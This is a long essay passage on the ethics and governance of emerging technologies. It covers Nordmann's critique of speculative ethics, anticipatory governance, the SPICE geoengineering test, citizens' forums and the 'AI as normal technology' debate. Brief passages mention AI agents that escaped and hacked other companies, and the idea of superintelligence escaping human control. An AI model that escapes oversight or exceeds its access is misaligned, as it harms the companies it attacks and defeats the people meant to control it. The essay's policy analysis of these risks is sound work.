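A critic could accuse Nordmann of dismissing every warning about the future. He responds mainly in a footnote about the statement that if global warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. This statement has the same grammar as an if-and-then, but he argues that people used it differently. They asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether anyone could stop it, instead of designing an ethics for a drowned country. These questions concern the present and the past, and researchers could investigate them.

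The climate forecast also required no new human capability. Burning fuel adds carbon dioxide to the air, and the warming follows from physics that scientists already understood. Nordmann observed in 2007 that nobody was calling for ethical consideration of life under water. Australia now offers residency to up to 280 people a year from Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, under a treaty that came into force in 2024, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice considered whether a country that loses its territory to the sea can remain a state. This order of events supports Nordmann, because governments took up the ethics of submerged countries after scientists had established the "if".

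AI forecasts are more speculative than climate forecasts but less speculative than forecasts of immortality. The growth in computing power is a measured trend, and the AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from how much AI already speeds up programmers, which is the kind of present fact Nordmann wanted people to examine. But the next step, from faster programming to superintelligence, assumes capabilities that nobody has built yet.

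### What defenders of speculation reply

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that the focus on speculation was misplaced. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, which will sometimes be an unlikely problem with enormous stakes. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance when they chose what to pursue, and would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

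This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ethicists should study only what is current or likely. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about opportunity costs, which already assumes that some questions are worth more than others. Roache and her opponents can therefore agree on the standard and still disagree about what meets it. Applying her standard requires estimating how likely an outcome is. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that people normally define risk as probability multiplied by impact, but that for many emerging technologies the probability is unknown. Roache's argument therefore makes Nordmann's reality checks more necessary.

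Armin Grunwald tried to keep speculation in reflection on technology without giving it false authority. He accepts speculative ideas provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge lies behind them. But he denies that such reflection can count as applied ethics, which tells people what to do, and calls it explorative philosophy instead. A philosopher studying brain implants in this way might ask what a vision of them assumes about the mind, how well anyone can support it, and why people find it attractive, without recommending a law.

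Nordmann could accept most of that. He too thought that people could learn about themselves from an imagined technology, as long as they did not mistake it for a forecast, and he borrowed the idea of "vision assessment" from Grunwald. Grunwald's distinction gives legislators a reason not to treat exploration as advice. But when a technology starts to arrive, they also have to decide when exploration should end and advice should begin, and the distinction by itself does not settle that. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* offers a partial answer, which is to match the method to the maturity of the technology. It interprets critics of speculative ethics as objecting mainly to assessing the specific consequences of a finished product when the research has barely begun.

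Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. She draws partly on environmental ethics, a field with a famous example of this. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every living thing before dying. Many readers felt that this would be wrong even though no human would suffer. The case helped persuade philosophers that nature might have value of its own, and it did not depend on anyone thinking the scenario likely.

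Routley's example works because no spending depends on it. A government that spends money or restricts research because of an imagined future needs some reason to expect that future, and the benefits Michelfelder describes do not provide one. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* recommends three practices that would help: grounding speculation in solid science, openly acknowledging that it is speculation, and examining the values researchers bring to it.

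### Nordmann's 2007 examples in 2026

Nordmann's list of if-and-then statements is now old enough to check. It gives mixed support to both sides.

#### Responsibility for machine agents

The futurologist Ian Pearson and others proposed holding machines responsible under criminal law. Lawmakers did eventually have to decide who is responsible for harm done by autonomous software, but they have generally chosen people and companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected, and the Commission never proposed the change. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for bad advice from its chatbot, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing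 in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product-liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

The question was therefore real, but Pearson's answer was of little use. Philosophers still debate whether robots could have moral standing. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* considers whether that debate is too far-fetched, and presents the philosopher David Gunkel's reply that ethics should test the limits of existing moral thinking.

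#### Reading mental states from brain data

Neurotechnology also became a policy question sooner than Nordmann's tone suggested. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a former senator's headset had collected. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and UNESCO adopted a global recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025.

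These rules mostly address a modest version of the worry, which Nordmann himself recorded in a footnote. The ethicists James Moor and John Weckert had suggested that reading thoughts might be difficult but detecting a state such as anger might be fairly easy. Consumer headsets do not read sentences from people's minds.

The 2006 workshop was wrong about 2020, but implants have since brought its forecast closer to being true than a reader of Nordmann would have expected. In 2023 two American teams enabled paralysed women to communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute by decoding their attempts to speak. In 2025 a team led from Stanford decoded words that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The researchers worried that the decoder could pick up private speech, so they tested a password that the user had to imagine before decoding would start. The technique still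 required surgery and the patient's cooperation, so it is a long way from secretly reading a stranger's thoughts.

#### Indefinite life extension

No treatment is known to stop human ageing, and nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at the age of 122. Policymakers debate related questions, such as whether drug regulators should treat ageing as a condition that a medicine can target, but no legislature has had to decide whether withholding immortality is murder. Anyone who spent the past two decades on that question was preparing for a problem that does not yet exist.

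#### What the examples say about the method

Nordmann's priorities have held up reasonably well. Connected devices that track people became a central concern of privacy law. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a whitener containing nanoparticles, from food because its scientists could not rule out damage to DNA.

His judgement of what was credible has held up less well. In 2007 he wrote that human-level machine intelligence "remains incredible". Bostrom warned against assuming that AI would still fall short in 2050, and the progress of AI agents by 2026 makes that warning look sensible. If ethicists had followed a rule to ignore whatever struck them as incredible, they would have missed the technology on the list that most needed early attention.

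Nordmann himself gave a better rule when he wrote that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking, for example, whether someone is already funding research based on it. The largest AI companies openly aim to build systems more capable than people and spend enormous sums on the attempt. By that standard, their plans deserve scrutiny now, whether or not they succeed.

The debates about brain data also show that speculation is sometimes useful. Chile's lawmakers acted before mind-reading devices existed, partly at the urging of neuroscientists who were looking ahead, and the resulting protection applied to a headset already on sale. The proposal for electronic persons had no such benefit, although debating it let experts reject a bad idea with little effort.

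### Whether talk of endpoints crowds out present harms

If people have a limited capacity for concern, we would expect talk of an AI catastrophe to reduce attention to the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors made this charge in 2023, urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They were referring to problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

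Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing from affecting the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, though not all three in every experiment.

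The existential headlines made people more worried about an existential disaster, raising ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and participants considered these harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment repeated the measurement and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. The evidence therefore counts against a large and reliable distraction effect, but a small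 one could still exist.

The experiments also test a narrower claim than Nordmann's. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but a researcher who spends a year on superintelligence cannot spend the same year on biased hiring software. Reading five headlines once also differs from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

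Existential risk does not seem to dominate news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks made up a small part of reporting from 27 countries, well behind harms to society and to legal rights. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who want public support for AI regulation therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

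#### Attention among policymakers

The charge is more plausible for governments, where a few officials and companies can set the agenda. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives began warning of catastrophe in 2023 to draw politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril notes that the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning that September and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

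That sequence of events does not establish the motive. Kayser-Bril also claims that American government documents from around 2016 did not count societal collapse among AI's risks, which is not quite right. The idea had reached officials well before 2023. A White House report from 2016 described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control and even cause extinction, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

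Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument premise by premise and found most of it unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves. They argue that ChatGPT's success explains the surge in AI investment better than talk of doom does, and that technology executives already had plenty of influence. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

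A better test came in 2025, when California's legislature passed laws on both catastrophic risks and companion chatbots in one session. Governor Newsom signed them within weeks of each other that autumn. The first requires the developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the second includes protections for children.

The EU AI Act's duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, where discrimination is a central concern. Critics of doomsday talk would predict this pattern. But the Commission said that technical standards were not ready and that the rules burdened business, so existential risk may have had nothing to do with the proposal.

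#### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections in November 2026 put both sets of concerns before voters. During the campaign, KERA News (2026) reported growing public unease about what AI would do to jobs, energy bills and society. AI safety was also a campaign issue. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) reports that many politicians called for immediate action in September after disturbing news from Anthropic.

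Political groups focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by late August, according to KERA News. One of them, Leading the Future, raised more than $100 million from technology executives and investors to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who campaigned for AI safety, lost a primary in June. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. The fight over regulation thus increased total attention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention is in fixed supply.

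The election cannot show what candidates would have discussed if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. They might have said more about biased decisions or misinformation. The time of legislators and their staff is also much harder to expand than voters' attention. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that congressional oversight of AI companies will increase in 2027. A committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so the subjects it chooses will test Nordmann's scarcity argument better than the campaign did.

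## The case for governing through institutions and public participation

In the 2000s, a group of American scholars proposed an approach they called anticipatory governance. Scientists and members of the public would consider several possible futures while a technology was still in the laboratory, then steer the research according to their conclusions. The approach was meant to help committees with time for only a few hearings, and bodies that fund research, decide which futures deserve attention without depending on anyone's prediction.

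Anticipatory governance grew out of a 2003 law in which Congress told the agencies funding nanotechnology to study its effects on society and seek regular input from the public. The National Science Foundation then funded two research centres on the subject. One, at Arizona State University, made anticipatory governance its central idea under its director, the political scientist David Guston. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defined it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible.

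### Foresight, engagement and integration

Guston uses "foresight" to mean producing several plausible futures for people to debate, without having to predict which one will happen. The centre's staff wrote short scenes about human enhancement, based on the scientific literature, and asked nanotechnology researchers to remove technical mistakes before classes and other groups discussed the scenes. They also ran a scenario workshop for a laboratory designing a tabletop device to detect disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appeared. Guston reports that the scientists changed the focus of their research as a result.

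Engagement brings researchers and the public together, and both are meant to learn from it. The centre's events ranged from a monthly science café in Phoenix, which drew 40 to 50 people, to a national citizens' forum.

Integration puts social scientists and philosophers inside laboratories. In one project, ten doctoral students carried out 20 studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, working with scientists to examine the scientists' decisions as they happened. Guston wants all three activities to run together, because participants in a public forum need scenarios to discuss and scientists need to hear what the participants concluded.

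The evidence that this approach works comes largely from the people who ran the projects. Guston says that scientists became more reflective and changed some of their laboratory practices, but does not measure how much. His later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), claims only that the approach can "contribute to bending the long arc of technoscience" in a humane direction, without completely solving the problem.

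In 2013 the British-based scholars Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a closely related framework called responsible innovation. It has four parts:

- Anticipation means thinking systematically about what is known, likely, plausible and possible.
- Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and accept that other people may see the problem differently.
- Inclusion brings new voices into decisions about research.
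- Responsiveness is the ability to change direction when public values or circumstances require it.

Responsiveness is the hardest to achieve. A project can publish scenarios, hold workshops and then carry on exactly as planned.

### Who decides what a technology is for

Supporters of public participation object on democratic grounds to starting from an endpoint. If a government accepts that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, it has little left to discuss except how to prepare. Unelected forecasters, some of whom work for the companies building the technology, have then settled much of the agenda. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, adds that forecasts usually assume present political arrangements will continue, so they can protect the status quo without anyone having to defend it.

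The case for public participation does not require ordinary people to be good forecasters, because policy also depends on what the technology is for, who gains and loses from it, and how much risk is acceptable. Forecasters have no special authority on those questions. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggested a cap of 1 per cent a month on the risk of existential catastrophe. Outside assessors might be able to judge whether a company is within the cap. But a risk of 1 per cent a month is about 11 per cent a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), and the people who would die in the catastrophe have at least as good a claim as any engineer to decide whether that is tolerable.

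Public funding gives people another reason to want a say. Guston observed in 2010 that most nanotechnology products on sale showed little sign of the revolutionary potential that justified most investment in the field. Taxpayers were funding research justified by a forecast that few of them had discussed.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to AI in *How AI Fails Us*. They criticize the goal of building autonomous machines that match and then exceed human intelligence in every area. They argue that pursuing this goal concentrates power, because if success means that a machine needs no help from people, its developers will put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people in making it. They cite Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, where about 150 people were working on the language model GPT-3. They estimate that the ratio of money to staff was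 about the same as at the Soviet state planning agency in 1975. They would rather see funders support many technologies that help people work together, and offer Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as models.

Part of this critique looks wrong five years later. Siddarth and colleagues called the pursuit of general intelligence unproductive, but the resulting systems have since proved famous conjectures and now do most of the programming at the leading laboratories. Much of their evidence of economic harm concerned earlier automation, which they acknowledge did not use today's AI methods. Their worry about power has held up much better, since a handful of companies build the most capable systems and each largely decides for itself how fast to proceed. That worry becomes even more serious if forecasts of superintelligence are right.

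The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject endpoint thinking more completely in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace today's debate to Vinge's writing in the 1990s and think that sweeping predictions about AI are more likely to lead smart people astray than to guide public action. They describe large language models as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, systematically reorganises relationships among people. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for advice is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote its training text. Farrell and Shalizi consider the technology's consequences impossible to predict, but think researchers can map them as they happen.

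That is sensible advice about gradual effects, such as changes in how offices run or how people find information. It is less useful for sudden, irreversible harms, because the effects would be mapped too late. Farrell and Shalizi also consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right, but a system can do damage without having motives. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked into other companies, whatever the reason they did it.

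### The SPICE balloon test

British research councils tried out many of these ideas on a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its scientists were studying whether people could cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the work took place indoors, but the engineers also planned to test part of the delivery system above a field in Norfolk. A balloon would hold up a hose at a height of one kilometre, and they would pump 150 litres of water through it. A working system would have been 20 times as high.

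The councils made the test conditional on a staged review, or "stage-gate". The team had to satisfy an independent panel on five points:

- It had identified the risks of the test and could keep them acceptably low.
- The test would comply with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
- It had described the technology's possible uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them.
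- It had found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on risk and regulation, the only subjects an ordinary safety review would have covered, but it wanted more work on communication, future uses and public views.

The councils had also asked for a public dialogue to inform the review. Parkhill and Pidgeon, then at Cardiff University, ran workshops with a few dozen members of the public. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reported that almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the idea of using the particles.

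Campaigners were less willing to let the test go ahead. After the team announced a date for it in September 2011, more than 50 organisations signed a petition opposing it. Some feared that even considering geoengineering would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. The test was then put off for at least six months, and in May 2012 the team cancelled it.

The project's leader, Matthew Watson, gave several reasons in a personal statement on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). No international agreement governed such research, and Watson felt that even a harmless demonstration was somewhat premature, though many colleagues disagreed. A patent application had also been filed for the delivery technology. The team had promised to publish its results and not to profit from them, but learned the details of the application only a year into the project. According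 to Scientific American's *Canceled*, one of the applicants had been an adviser at the workshop that gave rise to SPICE. Watson added that discussing these issues properly would take time. The test's results were meant to improve the project's computer models and would become less useful with each month of delay, so another postponement would have amounted to cancellation.

According to one statement published by the Science Media Centre, the unfinished review was reason enough to postpone the test. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* also reported that the main funder had not given its approval.

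The public dialogue did not stop the test, since its participants would have allowed it. The funder's power to withhold approval and the team's own doubts about rules and patents mattered more. But the dialogue did show that people can think spraying some water is harmless and still not want the technology it might lead to, a distinction that a safety review would have missed or confused. SPICE also showed a difficulty with consulting "the public", because the invited citizens and the organised campaigners gave different answers.

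Cancelling also had a drawback. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, told the Science Media Centre that geoengineering would probably be cheap enough for somebody to use it without any international agreement. A British funder's review could not have stopped Make Sunsets, an American start-up that released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government. Mexico responded by announcing a ban.

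In a *Nature* piece quoted in The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), Macnaghten and Owen argued that the councils should have had the review framework ready before anyone conceived the project, and that nobody should have announced a date until the team had met the criteria. Britain returned to outdoor experiments in 2025, when the government research agency ARIA announced a geoengineering programme worth about £57 million. The agency said at the outset that teams would have to publish environmental assessments and consult local people before any outdoor test.

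### What citizens' forums have changed

In the spring of 2008, Guston's centre organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum, the most ambitious American public participation exercise on nanotechnology. It brought together 74 people at six sites to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement. They read background material, met in person and online, and wrote recommendations. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82 per cent at the start to 66 per cent at the end, a difference of about a dozen people.

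Guston concluded that lay people can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology, though he accepted that concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants were reasonable. However, there is no sign that the forum changed a federal decision. Congress had required public input but had not obliged any agency to follow it. It was also an odd topic for critics of endpoint thinking to welcome, because many of the enhancements existed only in scenarios.

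OpenAI has since given public input a more direct effect. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from its models on contentious subjects. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how the models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it changed some passages that August and postponed or rejected other changes. Those passages affect a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But the participants ranked answers individually instead of deliberating together, OpenAI chose which of their preferences to accept, and it did not ask them whether it should build more capable systems.

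In Taiwan, a public forum contributed to legislation. In March 2024 the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and 447 volunteers then met online in small groups to discuss misleading content, including AI-generated scam advertisements that impersonated celebrities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Scams had already angered voters, so Taiwan would probably have passed some law anyway, but the forum gave legislators evidence that ordinary users would support strict duties on the platforms.

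### Private laboratories and the problem of speed

The research council could enforce the stage-gate because SPICE needed public money. The leading AI companies pay for their research with revenue and private investment, so a research council has no funding to withhold from them. Responsible innovation assumes that innovators and society will respond to each other, but Sonck, Asveld and colleagues point out in *Creative tensions* that little empirical data supports this idea, and they look for evidence in case studies of private companies.

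Congress could give public participation legal force by making the government approval proposed in the MONITOR Act depend on safety tests and on answers to questions like those put to SPICE about future uses and public views. Without such a law, a company can consult the public about how its chatbot should behave and still make the larger decisions alone.

Slowness is a harder problem to solve. The SPICE review was still open eleven months after its panel first met. In Kokotajlo's median forecast, the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every five months. Taiwan went from a forum to a law in four months, but it was dealing with a familiar crime and a fairly obvious remedy. A forum on how fast AI should develop would have to consider evidence that is much harder to assess.

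Governments can avoid some of the delay by consulting people before a decision becomes urgent. A citizens' panel could not meet in time to deal with an escaped AI agent, but it could decide in advance what level of risk should trigger a pause. Participation might also suit some people who want a halt. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it, but they did not say how to establish that support. A series of public forums would be one way.

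### Whether anticipation needs a forecast

Some critics doubt that anticipatory governance can avoid relying on prediction. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann extended his earlier attack on speculative ethics to anticipation itself. He agreed that people should prepare for the unexpected, as firefighters do when they train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station. But they can train for this because planes, power stations and crashes already exist. A world transformed by new technology would contain people with different experiences and values, and Nordmann thought it incoherent to try to anticipate how the technology would affect them.

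Nordmann also thought that trying to anticipate the future encourages an illusion of control over history and can distract people from the present. He gave the example of fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. He would prefer people to treat an imagined world as a proposal and ask whether they want it, rather than whether it is coming.

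Guston worried that an "ethical ostrich" that ignored the future might help perpetuate present injustices. Chile's early protection of brain data gives his view some support. The protection proved useful, even though Nordmann had used mind-reading machines as an example of something nobody could usefully anticipate.

Urueña replied to Nordmann in the journal *NanoEthics* by distinguishing four ways of using the future. A predictive approach estimates what is likely, as a weather forecast does. A strategic approach picks a future to reach or avoid and works out the steps. An exploratory approach compares several futures, and a critical one examines the visions already in circulation, including who promotes them and who benefits. Urueña argues that Nordmann's concept of anticipation covers only prediction, which Guston and the founders of responsible innovation, like Nordmann, reject as a basis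 for governing. Nordmann also recommends examining the assumptions behind technological visions, which Urueña counts as anticipation, so their disagreement is partly about what the word means.

But these approaches rely on forecasts more than their defenders admit. Guston suggested that plausibility might complement or even replace probability, but many futures are plausible, and somebody has to choose which ones to present to the public. Stilgoe and his colleagues included what is "likely" in their account of anticipation, and judging what is likely requires at least a rough forecast. Urueña concedes that exploring scenarios is not enough to decide what to do, and that organisers often monitor participants' learning poorly.

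Suppose a minister can afford one new research laboratory and is considering three scenarios: AI causes mass unemployment, helps terrorists make a pathogen, or changes very little. If one laboratory would be useful in all three, the minister can fund it without estimating any probabilities. Otherwise, the choice depends partly on how likely the minister thinks each scenario is. The public can dispute that estimate if the minister publishes it, but not if the minister claims only to be exploring the future.

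## The case for ordinary policymaking and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should build most of their AI policy from measures that would be useful whichever scenario came true. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could reach a transformative endpoint and still be normal in their sense. They doubt that AI will reach that endpoint suddenly, or that governments need drastic powers to cope with it.

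### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology. They describe today's AI as a tool that people can control, and they predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its economic effects will take decades to arrive. They recommend treating it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, mainly by regulating how people use it.

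Their prediction describes what they consider the median outcome. They attach no probability to it, and argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, they stressed that human choices could still lead to radically different futures. This makes the prediction hard to separate from their policy advice. If regulators follow the advice and AI spreads slowly as a result, the advice will have helped make the prediction come true.

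### Why they expect diffusion to take decades

A new AI method affects the economy only after companies have turned it into products and people have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each step has its own speed limit. Their main example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

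Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The American health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious about adopting such tools.

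Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that *AI as Normal Technology* studied the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital takes months to buy sepsis software, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It adds that AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models, and that most of the acceleration in its scenarios happens inside those companies.

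Both accounts can be right. Doctors can adopt a chatbot in a year while hospitals take decades to reorganise around it, and productivity depends mostly on the reorganising. The diffusion argument is therefore fairly strong for the economy as a whole, but much weaker for the AI laboratories, where AI came to write most of the code within a few years.

### Misuse needs a separate argument

Slow diffusion gives little protection against criminals because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt, as Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

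They use phishing to explain where defences should go. Someone who wants to break into a company might collect employees' personal details from social media, ask an AI model to write persuasive emails, and use the passwords victims give away. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Training the model to refuse such requests would block many honest users but few determined criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI model wrote the message.

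### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments face a dilemma. The risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence is a reason to put a few powerful systems under central control. But if AI is a normal technology, the greater dangers are inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, which central control could make worse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will soon agree, so they recommend policies that would stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

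One such policy is to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Governments could pay for research into how criminals use AI, since little is known about it, and require companies to report failures. The main public database of AI incidents relies on news stories, so it misses whatever journalists do not cover. Officials could also tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them decide. They would then judge every AI policy partly by what people could learn from it. This standard can favor either open or closed models, because outside researchers can study an open model more easily, but a company can watch for misuse more easily if its model stays on its own servers.

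The other policy is to build resilience. Some measures protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Others give governments more technical expertise, protect whistleblowers or help defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect all of these to help however AI develops. They also favour competition between AI developers, open model releases and several regulators instead of one, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these last measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

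Narayanan and Kapoor reject most nonproliferation policies, which try to prevent harm by limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licensing developers and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such rules would be almost impossible to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the rules would make society more fragile. If thousands of products relied on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

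The AI Futures Project finds it surprising that wider access to AI would help governments respond to a crisis. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is good, but it concerns control rather than resilience. Variety makes a system harder to bring down all at once but also harder to steer, so a government should want it when the worry is a single point of failure, but not when it may need to stop a dangerous activity quickly.

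### Software flaws and pathogens

Cybersecurity is the best precedent for resilience. When worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

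Advances in AI tested this approach in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave selected defenders access to it. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla used it to make 271 additional repairs to the Firefox browser in one release, more than 20 times the monthly average.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had more trouble. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Anthropic's scans of these projects had found 1,587 confirmed serious flaws by late May. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of them, and 75 had been repaired. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Meanwhile, attackers were on average exploiting flaws less than a day after they became public. For flaws on a US government list of those already under attack,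 the median time to full repair had risen from 32 days to 43. AI can therefore favour defenders who have engineers to spare, but finding flaws faster does not help an organisation that cannot repair them.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* adds protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures to the list.

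The case for resilience is harder to make for biological threats. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas even the fastest vaccines have taken most of a year to develop and test. Screening DNA orders is also itself a form of nonproliferation, since it limits who can obtain something dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because bombs need scarce enriched uranium. Their position is easier to defend as a preference for restricting scarce physical materials rather than software than as a general objection to restriction.

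### When an intervention is extraordinary

In May 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson praised the "normal" thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and thought it fitted an economy with average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. But he asked what would happen if it was wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He concluded that AI's risks were abnormal, partly because its developers could not foresee what it would be able to do. He said he could understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal and stop companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

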